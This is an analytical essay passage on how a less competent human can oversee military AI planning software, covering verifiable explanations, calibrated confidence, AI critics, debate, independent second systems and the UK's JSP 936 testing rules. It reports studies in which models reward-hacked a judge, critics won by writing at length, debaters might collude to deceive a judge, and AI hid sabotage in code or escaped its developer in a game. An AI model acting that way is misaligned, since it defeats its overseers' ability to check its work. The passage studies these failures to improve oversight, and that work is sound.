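Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, they think being able to verify the answer matters more than whether the explanation describes how the software actually reached it. They reviewed 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together beat either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three the AI's recommendation and confidence score were enough to achieve this without an explanation. These results fit the argument impressively well, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification.

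Their main example is a maze. If software claims that a maze has a way out, a person may have to search for a long time to find it. But if the software highlights a route, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The checker has to know what a wall is but doesn't have to be good at solving mazes.

The method fails if the question is which of three exits has the shortest route, because a highlighted route to one exit shows only that the route exists. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest route to every exit would solve this, but the checker would still have to trust that each route was the shortest to that exit.

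An operator can check the fuel, timings and ranges in a plan for a river crossing, much as someone can check a highlighted route by following it. But a highlighted line on a map can't establish that the eastern crossing is the best available, just as it can't establish that a route is the shortest.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested how the effort of checking an AI's advice affects overreliance. People chose among four exits from a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the largest mazes, highlighting the suggested route made people accept fewer wrong suggestions. In the smaller mazes it made no measurable difference, probably because solving them unaided was not much harder than checking the route. Written directions ("left, up, right") gave the same information as the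 highlighted route but took far more effort to check, and even in the largest mazes they worked no better than no explanation.

The experiment's design favored explanations in one respect. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the researchers drew the route through a wall, so a careful reader could always find the mistake. A bad military plan may contain no such visible flaw.

Designers can still make many factual claims easy to check by linking each one to its source. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares ways of helping people verify an AI system's answers about documents. Explanations written by a language model increased reliance and trust and were associated with poorer error detection, while displaying relevant source passages reduced reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which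 explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on wrong answers when sources were provided or when the wrong explanations contained visible inconsistencies.

If the plan states that the eastern bank is firm, a link to the patrol's report lets the major see when the patrol was there and what it wrote. Anyone who can read the report can do this check. The check won't reveal a false prediction or a danger the plan leaves out.

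### Committing first and questioning the advice

Some designs change the procedure instead of the content. The screen may hide the recommendation until the operator has entered an answer, or delay the explanation. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing because they force people to think.

Vasconcelos and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment with cognitive forcing by Buçinca and colleagues, people followed both wrong and right advice less often. They did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a later test of 400 people that used gentler measures, including a permanent warning about relying on the AI and highlighting of uncertain words. According to Palod and colleagues, these measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but did not make people's reliance more appropriate overall.

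When software is very accurate, making its overseer more suspicious causes more errors than it prevents. Suppose a delay raises the share of the software's mistakes that the overseer catches from 60% to 70%, but also raises the share of correct recommendations that the overseer rejects from 10% to 15%. If the software is right in 95% of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, the overseer catches five more mistakes and rejects about 48 more correct recommendations.

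Committing to an answer first does not necessarily protect people from persuasion. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When they were wrong and the AI was right, 77% of those without experience of AI switched after reading a text explanation, compared with 51% of those with experience. For the inexperienced group, text seemed to be the most convincing kind of explanation whether or not the suggestion was right.

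A better use for the major's first answer is to decide which cases to check again. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time, the major is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 yes-or-no judgments about vehicles, they disagree on 32, and the software is right in 28 or 29 of those. If the major wins every disagreement, accuracy falls to 70%. But those 32 cases include three or four of the software's five mistakes. If the brigade sends a drone to look again at only those vehicles, it can find most of the mistakes with about a third of the flights needed to recheck all 100. This works even when the major is less accurate than the software, as long as they make different mistakes. Real people's mistakes overlap with the software's more than this example assumes, so in practice the checks would find fewer of the software's mistakes.

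Committing first is harder in planning, because nobody can write a rival plan in a minute. Before seeing the plan, the major could instead write down what would rule it out, such as sending heavy vehicles across the soft ground near the eastern bank. That would keep the major from unknowingly changing standards to fit a polished plan.

Other designs make operators question the advice by presenting evidence for and against several options without recommending one. Fok and Weld call this evaluative AI and suggest that it may stop people from fixing on the first answer they see. It keeps operators busy but leaves them to weigh the evidence. If the software weighs evidence better than they do, hiding its recommendation withholds its most useful output. Showing the recommendation together with the best case against it would lose less useful information.

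### Confidence ratings and selective review

Confidence ratings can direct operators' attention even when they don't understand the system's recommendations. The screen shows an estimated probability that each recommendation is right, and the operator reviews only the less certain ones. This works only if the ratings are calibrated, meaning that recommendations rated 90% likely to be right are right about 90% of the time.

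Suppose an overseer rejects 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. The software makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are each 99% likely to be right and the other 20 are each 70% likely to be right.

With no review, the expected number of errors is 0.8 among the 80 confident recommendations and 6 among the 20 uncertain ones, or 6.8 in total. If the overseer reviews only the uncertain ones, they correct 3.6 of the 6 errors but reject 1.4 of the 14 right answers, which leaves 3.8 errors in that group and 4.6 in total. If the overseer reviews all 100, they also correct about half an error in the confident group but reject about 8 of its 79 right answers, which raises the total to about 12.

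The same overseer, with the same skill, either removes a third of the errors or nearly doubles them, depending on which cases they review. By the veto formula, this overseer should review only recommendations with a stated confidence below about 86%. If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed target, the limit for strike recommendations rises to about 98%.

Choosing what to review takes no military skill, since the operator only has to read a number. The review itself does take skill, though less than the machine has on average. On the uncertain cases, the ratio of the overseer's hit rate to their false alarm rate only needs to be above 7 to 3. The overseer may still not manage this if the cases that are hard for the software are hard for people too. If the hit rate on those 20 cases falls to 30% and the false alarm rate rises to 20%, reviewing them increases the total from 6.8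 errors to 7.8, and the brigade would do better to spend the time on another photograph.

Selective review also suits the reviewers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and the system's known weaknesses. The study did not establish that selective review made them more accurate.

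An interface can also withhold the recommendation when the software is unsure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that the effect on users' acceptance of later advice depends on their expertise. Experts who received advice on every case accepted less of it over time, while those whose software sometimes abstained seemed to stay more receptive. But withholding a recommendation that is 70% likely to be right deprives the overseer of evidence that may be better than their own.

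### How to measure calibration

To measure calibration, testers group past recommendations by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. Of 200 recommendations made with 70% confidence, about 140 should be right. If only 110 are, the software is overconfident.

Testing a high confidence rating takes many cases. Software that is right 97% of the time would still get 80 recommendations in a row right about one time in 11, so a perfect score on 80 is weak evidence for a claim of 99%. Over 1,000 recommendations, it would make about 30 mistakes, compared with about 10 for software that is right 99% of the time, and that difference is easy to detect.

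Good calibration is not enough. The software in the example is right 93.2% of the time overall. If it gave every recommendation a confidence rating of 93.2%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the overseer could not tell which 20 were doubtful.

The Brier score takes both qualities into account. For each recommendation, testers subtract the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) from the stated probability and square the result. They then average the squares over all cases, and a lower score is better. The expected score is 0.050 for the software that separates its recommendations into 99% and 70% groups, and 0.063 for the version that always states 93.2%. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) recommend this kind of score for machines that assess their own competence. They add that it measures how accurate the self-assessment is, not how well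 the machine does the task.

Language models may lack the information needed to flag their own mistakes. Zhu and colleagues reworded the answers in which a model had the least confidence so that they sounded unsure. This barely improved readers' judgments, and rewording every answer worked about as well, because the models' confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The answers came from small models, so newer and larger systems may do better.

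Forecasts about plans are harder to test, because a brigade carries out too few operations of any one kind, such as river crossings, to provide enough real results. Software tested on simulated battles may be well calibrated only for the simulator.

### New conditions and enemy deception

A confidence rating calibrated on past cases is reliable for a new case only if the new case resembles them. Snow, a new type of vehicle or a different city can make the software less accurate without lowering its stated confidence. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a machine assesses itself largely using its own model of the task. If that model is wrong, the self-assessment may be wrong too.

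An enemy can cause the same failure deliberately. Suppose that, in tests, a certain kind of image showed 99 real rocket launchers for every decoy, so the software correctly gives such images a confidence of 99%. The enemy then builds more decoys, until such images show 33 for every 99 real launchers. The software recognises images as well as before and still reports 99% confidence, but only 75% of these images now show a real launcher.

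In the worked example, the 80 confident recommendations would then contain 20 mistakes instead of 0.8. The overseer would not review them, because the screen marks them as safe. Selective review would leave about 24 mistakes. Reviewing everything would leave about 18 if the overseer could still spot 60% of the mistakes, but that is doubtful if the overseer sees only the same photographs of good decoys.

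Software can detect some new conditions itself. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, note that a confidence estimate made before a mission soon becomes outdated. Their robot predicts what it should observe next and compares that prediction with its sensor readings. A "surprise index" adds up the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one observed, so a value near zero means a very unexpected observation. When the index falls below a set threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task again and gives its supervisor a new confidence rating.

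This should work well for fallen debris, which looks different from a clear road, but badly for a decoy, which is designed to look like what the software was built to recognize.

### DARPA's competency-aware machine learning

DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme aimed to develop machines that keep assessing their own performance as conditions change and report it in a form people can understand. In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the programme manager, Jiangying Zhou, imagined a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so in such conditions more than 1,000 times. The other has 99% accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts.

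The passenger can choose without driving well, but needs some statistics. If the second car succeeded 98 times out of 99, its true accuracy is very probably above 94%, so it is the better choice despite its short record. This assumes that tonight's rain resembles the rain on those 99 occasions.

DARPA awarded contracts worth $20.9 million to SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems in autumn 2019, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. The plan was for three years of research and a year of demonstrations, some of them on military platforms. Israelsen and colleagues report that DARPA asked for measures of whether a machine's self-assessment covered every influence on its competence, got the effect of each right and predicted performance accurately, and whether the machine then performed at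 the predicted level.

BAE Systems developed the MindfuL software with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its first release could detect when a system had entered an environment it had not been trained for, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*. DARPA also funded academic work such as *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023). The programme is complete, according to DARPA's *CAML*, which names no fielded system that uses the results. CAML seems to have produced useful methods and prototypes, but no public evidence that they work in a wartime headquarters.

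The best evidence that confidence ratings help people supervise a machine comes from simple simulations. Israelsen and colleagues describe a study in which 255 people decided whether to authorise or cancel trips by a delivery robot that had to evade a pursuer. People who saw ratings of both the likely outcome and the quality of the robot's planning completed more deliveries than the other groups, without having to plan a route themselves.

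In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 people guided a simulated robot past craters, by hand or on automatic control. Before each task, the robot ran 100 simulations and displayed its confidence on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". Teams failed less often with these reports, but participants' stated trust hardly changed. Participants also abandoned more tasks when they had the reports, so some of the improvement came from caution. The simulations used the actual positions of the obstacles, and no planner has such information about an enemy who moves.

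### A screen for one minute

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) analyses an imaginary AI assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If a recommendation keeps changing or takes too long to understand, controllers may stop looking at the assistant's advice, or follow it without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues note that AI systems routinely lack proper methods for reporting uncertainty, and that a warning when a system nears the limits of the conditions it was designed for would help but may be hard to build.

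Most adults read about 240 words a minute, so the major has no time to read a full reasoning trace. A more useful screen would show links to the reports the software used, the time of the latest one, the confidence rating with the number of similar cases it is based on, and any sign that conditions differ from those in testing. The major can use each of these without being a better planner than the software. The strongest objection to the plan could come last, for the major to read if there is time.

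Larwood and colleagues also suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. This monitoring would have to account for the confidence ratings. An operator who accepts all 80 recommendations marked 99% is doing what selective review requires, but one who accepts all 20 marked 70% has probably stopped reviewing.

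## Other machines as checkers for a less competent human

Even with the best screen, the major has to check the machine's plan alone. An army could add other machines to help. AI researchers call this scalable oversight, meaning methods that aim to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI system. According to Gaube and colleagues, catching an error depends partly on the overseer's ability and partly on how detectable the error is. Scalable oversight tries to make errors easier to detect, since the major is unlikely to become as capable as the software.

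One worry is that a major who can't judge one machine will have to judge two when a second is added as a checker. How serious this is depends on what question the major still has to answer.

### Splitting the plan into parts

Suppose the planning software has to break its river-crossing plan into 20 claims, each small enough for a person to check. Some are easy to check, for example that the guns can reach the western site or that the bridging trucks can arrive by three o'clock. Twenty officers could check one claim each within a minute, but a brigade headquarters may not have 20 officers free at night. In 2018 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, a method of training AI based on a similar idea.

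An officer has to judge each claim, and the major has to judge whether the claims together show that the plan will work. The major's task is much harder, because the software wrote the list and any danger it overlooked won't be there. Some claims are also no easier to judge when split into smaller ones. For example, whether shelling in the west will hold the enemy's reserve depends on whether its commander expects a crossing there and is willing to wait for one, and officers would have to predict both.

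Splitting a plan into claims also increases false alarms. If officers wrongly object to 1% of true claims, and their mistakes are independent, they will raise at least one wrong objection to 18% of sound plans with 20 claims each. If they wrongly object to 10% of true claims, they will do so for 88% of these plans. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time and officers catch 90% of its mistakes. By the veto formula for yes-or-no questions, their vetoes help only if they reject fewer than 5% of its sound plans. At 20 claims per plan, this means no more than about one wrong objection per 400 true claims. Officers might manage this for gun ranges and map references, but probably not for predictions. Wrong objections do much less damage if they only prompt a second look at the claim.

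### An AI critic

A critic is an AI system that looks for flaws in another system's work. In the river crossing, the critic reads the planner's plan along with the patrol reports. It might object that the plan sends tanks over ground that a patrol found too soft. The major checks the patrol's report and decides whether the objection is true and whether it matters. This takes far less skill than judging the whole plan. A critic can also point out what a plan is missing, such as engineers to clear mines.

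*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI critics on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. One AI model proposed a solution, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, compared with hearing only the proposer defend its answer. The judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more right ones, which is what an overseer of accurate software needs. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique brought no measurable improvement.

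In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and it seems to have led the judge to check less. In one pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. A tired major with a critic could easily check less too.

Where the critic helped, the weaker judge scored within about three points of the critic. The judge was mostly repeating the critic's opinion, so the check was about as good as the critic. These judges were AI models, but Elasky and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invented problems.

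Even a mediocre critic can help by choosing what the major reviews. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 950 are right, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. It flags 40 mistakes and 190 right answers. An overseer who rejects 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, and who reviews only the flagged cases, corrects 24 mistakes and rejects 19 right answers. Total errors fall from 50 to 45. The same overseer reviewing all 1,000 recommendations would raise the total to 115. (This assumes that the critic and the overseer do not struggle with the same cases.)

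Real critics may be too lenient to do even this. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested AI models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. With standard prompts, the models rejected on average only 35% of the proposals that experts considered unsound, along with 9% of the sound ones. A veto with those rates improves decisions only if fewer than about 80% of the original recommendations are right. More aggressive prompts raised the rejection rate for unsound proposals to 85%, but the models' overall score rose only from 49% to 57%, so they must also have rejected many more sound proposals.

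Training can also make a critic worse by teaching it to persuade the judge instead of finding flaws. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver gradually learned to win approval for wrong answers, a failure known as reward hacking. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. In early runs, however, the critic won almost every case by writing at great length, because the judge favoured long texts. Word limits of up to 150 words stopped this but reduced clarity somewhat.

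### A debate before a human judge

In a debate, one AI system argues for crossing in the east and another for crossing in the west. Each attacks the other's arguments for a few rounds, and then the major picks a side. That choice is the only human judgment in the process, and it has to settle the whole question. Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

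In two studies from 2024, debate helped judges who lacked the debaters' information much more than judges who had the same information but weaker judgment. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues asked questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used AI judges and a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

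In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI it oversees widens. AI models played four games against each other: debate, the party game Mafia, hiding and finding sabotage in computer code, and a role-play called Wargames. The researchers measured general ability in Elo ratings, which are used in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about one point for every ten the opponent scores. They also allowed for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then helps check a stronger one still. At a gap of 400 points, even with the best number of steps in the chain, they calculated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in sabotaged code and 9.4% in Wargames.

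The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge could pick the right side half the time by tossing a coin. All the models are now old, and Wargames was about an AI system escaping from its developer, so its result is not evidence about military planning. The more durable finding is that the effect of greater ability depends on the kind of task. In debate, stronger models were better at judging but no better at misleading a judge. With sabotaged code, extra ability helped the saboteur more than the inspector.

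*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on human judges. The researchers ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific topics such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, each in three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view.

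Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%, when people questioned a single AI adviser that the researchers had told to defend either the true or the false statement. When the researchers combined several people's votes and weighted them by confidence, accuracy after a debate reached 65.3%. AI judges improved less reliably. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

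So debate helps people, but not nearly enough for the major. Someone who picks the true side 57.6% of the time, whichever side the software is on, has a hit rate of 57.6% and a false alarm rate of 42.4%. The ratio of the two is 1.4, but overruling software that is right 95% of the time requires a ratio above 19. The weighted votes reach 1.9, and even the most confident judgments in the study, which were right 75% of the time, reach only 3. A judge who is equally good at recognising either side should let the debate decide only if they are more accurate than the software. Trained officers would probably judge a debate about a river crossing better than these participants judged mirror life, but they should still weigh the debate against the software's record rather than let the winner decide.

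Debate also depends on the debaters actually opposing each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. A debater can also build an argument so long that neither the opponent nor the judge can find the false step. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

### AI judgment when nobody has the answer

A critic or debater that evaluates a military plan has to tell good ideas from bad ones when no test settles the matter. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures this ability with AI safety research proposals written by an AI model. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark uses only scores that the researchers gave with strong confidence, and it consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points.

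The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the benchmark 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way, and chance could explain almost all the models' scores. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so a model that is good at doing work may not be good at judging proposals for it.

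These scores may underrate the models, because the answer key consists of researchers' opinions. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong. The researchers also benefited from discussion. An army testing a critic of military plans would also have to rely on experts' opinions for much of its answer key, because it never carries out the plans it rejects.

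Choosing between research proposals is still very different from making decisions in war. No enemy reacts to a research proposal, nobody has to choose within a minute, and a bad choice usually wastes months of work rather than getting people killed. TASTE is a good reason to test an AI critic on military plans before relying on it, but it doesn't show how well the critic would do.

### An independently built second system

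An army could also buy two systems from different suppliers and have both answer the same question. The crossing plan assumes that the enemy's reserve is near the western site, so each system checks that assumption against its own data. If both confirm it, the plan goes ahead. The major decides, or sends a drone to look, only if their answers differ.

Suppose each system is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of cases. They agree in 90.5% of cases, so about 0.3% of their agreed answers are wrong. Now suppose half of each system's errors are shared. In 1,000 cases, both systems get the same 25 wrong, and each gets another 25 wrong that the other gets right. They agree 950 times, and 25 of those answers, or about 2.6%, are wrong.

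| Errors shared | Agreed answers in 1,000 | Agreed but wrong | Share of agreed answers that are wrong | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 905 | 2.5 | 0.3% | 95 |
| Half | 950 | 25 | 2.6% | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 0 |

If half of the machines' errors are shared, the risk that they agree on a wrong answer is more than nine times what a commander would estimate by assuming the errors are independent.

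A less competent human becomes useful when two systems disagree. If they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, and if they are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the right one. The major therefore only has to choose better than a coin toss to improve the result. If the systems' errors are independent and the major chooses correctly in 60% of the 95 disagreements, total errors fall from 50 to about 40. If a drone settled every disagreement, only two or three errors would remain. If the systems shared half their errors, 25 would remain even with the drone.

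An army can also use the disagreements to work out how many errors the two systems share, without knowing the right answer in any single case. If both are wrong in a fraction s of all cases, they disagree in 2 × (0.05 − s) of them. Independent systems should disagree in 9.5% of cases. If these two disagree in only 5% of logged cases, about half of each system's errors are shared, provided that each system really is right 95% of the time in current conditions.

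The method works less well for whole plans. Two planners may propose different crossings that would both succeed, so their disagreement needn't mean that either is wrong. It would be better to ask the second system whether the first one's plan would work. If it answers no, the major must choose between the two systems as a layperson would between experts, though the second system's reasons may include something the major can check.

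### Where shared errors come from

Shared data is the simplest reason two systems make the same mistake, for example when both read the same outdated database entry. The companies in the US Air Force's DASH 3 trial wrote their planning tools separately, but all of them worked from the same briefing and the same spreadsheets of approximate performance figures. A wrong missile range in those spreadsheets would have introduced the same error into every tool's plans.

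Even when two contractors' systems use different data, they may be built on the same commercial language model, or on models that learned from much the same text. Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges that discussed a debate before answering, and used prompts to give some judges a mistaken belief. In panels of seven copies of one model, discussion lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be chance. Copies in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven drawn from different models, the pattern was reversed and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had more varied prompts, so the variety of models may not be the only reason they did better. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven brought no reliable gain in either kind of panel.

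Suppliers are another source of shared error. A company that sells both the planner and the critic may test them in the same simulator, and its engineers may build the same assumption about the enemy into both. It also has little commercial reason to build a critic that exposes its planner's faults. Buying the critic from a rival company helps, but the two companies can still hire the same retired officers as advisers and train their software on the same doctrine.

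### Secrecy, time and an enemy who adapts

None of the experiments above used a military task. In war, secrecy would make several of these methods harder to use. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a post from a British AI security laboratory, raises the problem of explaining a system's reasoning without exposing secrets to adversaries. A critic may object to the eastern crossing because of an intercepted message that the major isn't cleared to read, so the major can't check the objection. Secrecy also discourages the use of checkers from independent suppliers, since every additional supplier needs access to classified data. An ally's software might make usefully different mistakes, but the ally may be unwilling to share the intelligence behind its answers.

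The methods also differ in how much time they take. Reading at 240 words a minute, the major would need about two and a half minutes for the debates that Carro and colleagues used, which is longer than the major has. A critique of 150 words takes less than 40 seconds, which leaves the major about 20 seconds to open one report. A second system takes none of the major's time unless it disagrees with the first. Debate would be better suited to the day before the crossing, when the brigade commander still has hours to choose between east and west.

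An enemy who learns that the brigade uses a critic may try to deceive the critic as well as the planner. A few false radio messages about mines in the east could make the critic object to a good plan, and the delay alone might be enough for the enemy. In a debate, the same messages would help the wrong side, and the honest debater might have no other source with which to refute them. LASR also warns that human oversight can't always keep pace with manipulation and spoofing.

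The best defence is probably a second system with different sensors. A decoy that looks like a rocket launcher in a photograph may not give off a launcher's heat or radio signals, so the enemy would have to build a more expensive decoy to fool both systems. If the enemy succeeds, though, both systems will give the same wrong answer. The log will then contain fewer disagreements than before, and the major will have less reason to send the drone.

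## Testing, operating limits and audits

An army can test the planning software for months beforehand, restrict where and how a brigade may use it, and study the software's record afterwards, so the army doesn't have to rely on what the major can work out in one minute. Specialists then do most of the judging, and they assess how the software performs over many decisions instead of whether one plan is good.

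The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its rules for this in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually called JSP 936, which expressly covers software that develops courses of action. The Ministry accepts that people may be unable to explain how a machine reached an individual decision. It writes that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems". Testing can measure performance even when nobody can explain the decision.

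The latest public version is V1.1 of November 2024, although the Ministry promised a review at least every two years. Many of its requirements are compulsory, but the cover note describes it as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". A team that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if the team assesses and manages the extra risk. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, October 2026) still urged the new government to invest in mandatory testing.

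### Who approves what

Under JSP 936, each use of AI gets a rating for ethical risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A committee for the whole of Defence, such as the one that approves investments |
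| Moderate or minor | The service or organisation concerned, which may delegate the decision |

The rating covers only the risk that remains if all safeguards work as intended. One of those safeguards may be the major's check of the software's recommendations. Suppose the software makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, and the project team expects operators to catch 90% of them, leaving five. If operators catch only 60%, 20 mistakes get through, and someone at too low a level may have approved the project. A team that counts a human check as a safeguard should therefore measure how well it works before anyone approves the project.

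The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, that each have a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers make sure that the right procedures exist, and they submit a yearly statement backed by evidence. They do not develop, test or certify systems, so the reliability of their statements depends on other people's tests. All of them reported that their biggest difficulty was finding enough qualified and experienced staff. The Pentagon, which had 378 uses of AI by February 2026, has a similar problem. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, recommends that it address the staffing needs of its responsible-AI work.

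The approver needs to be able to judge whether the simulated river crossings in the test report resemble real ones, or to know which experts to trust on that question. Neither requires planning crossings better than the software does. Relying on experts is still deference, but the approver has months to check their credentials.

### Limits on place, time, target and force

Operating limits are the conditions, places, times and actions for which an army has tested and approved a system. JSP 936 calls the tested conditions the "operational design domain" and requires measures that constrain the system's behaviour, for example in space, time or function.

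For the brigade's planning software, the approval might cover river crossings in open country but not in towns. It might require reports less than six hours old, allow only military vehicles as targets, and forbid heavy artillery within a kilometre of an inhabited village. It might expire after three months or whenever the supplier changes the software. The software could enforce some of these limits by refusing to produce a plan.

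The major can apply the rest without being a good planner, since recognising a town or reading the time on a report takes only ordinary military competence. Setting the limits is harder, because the designers have to know which conditions affect the software. The Ministry warns that AI can respond to different features of its data than a human would, so low sun on the water might cause more errors than a street full of rubble.

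Operating limits also correct a weakness in one of the directive's standards. The Ministry suggests that a new system may be acceptable if its performance is "Globally At Least Equivalent" to whatever it replaces. In the made-up exercises, the software easily meets this standard overall, but in towns it succeeds only 40% of the time, less often than the major. Testers who applied the standard separately to each kind of terrain would approve the software for open country only.

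A commander in the field should be free to tighten the limits, for example by forbidding all shelling near a village that has just taken in refugees. Loosening them should normally need approval from the people who hold the test results, because it means using the software in conditions where its record is poor or unknown. This rule would be too strict in some emergencies. If a brigade is trapped in a town and its planners are dead, software that succeeds 40% of the time may be the best means of planning left. The army could let the brigade commander use it there, as long as the log records who decided and why.

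### Control by design or control in battle

If testing and limits work, an army could make them its main safeguard and stop relying on real-time override. One reason to do so is that an overseer with worse judgment than the software usually makes its decisions worse. Designers also have months to decide what to change, while an officer may have a minute to decide on a veto. One correction by the designers improves every copy of the software, whereas the officer's veto changes only one plan. Limits also work when the enemy has jammed the radio link and nobody can veto anything.

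The usual objection is that designers cannot foresee the battle. The Ministry accepts part of this, writing that nobody is likely to be able to identify every input outside a system's intended design. On 6 July 2026 a group of Russian drones, beyond their operators' control, attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that their AI had learned to target fuel canisters and was heading for some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and killed three civilians running for shelter. Cole and Wilkinson describe this as reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of civilian deaths from a weapon with no human involvement.

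No operator could have called that drone off. But it was easy to foresee that petrol stations would have both fuel and civilians, and Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. The attack is therefore better evidence against badly chosen limits than against limits in general. The error in the flight path fits the objection better. Even so, a limit that kept the drones out of the city would have prevented the deaths, although nobody had predicted that error.

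An operating limit can confine software to tested conditions even if nobody knows what would go wrong outside them. JSP 936 also requires testers to show that a system behaves safely when given inputs from outside those conditions. Somebody still has to notice when the conditions change, however. Stopping the software as the brigade entered the town would also leave the staff to plan without it, perhaps when they most needed help, and after a year of skill fade their own plans might be poor.

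Real-time control therefore remains necessary, but it can concentrate on whether the software should be running. Consistent with this, the directive requires users to monitor whether the surroundings still match the tested conditions, and to withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. It only recommends that an expert check the AI's output in important or risky decisions. The directive is right to give monitoring and withdrawal priority over expert checks when the software is better than the expert.

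### How many trials a claim needs

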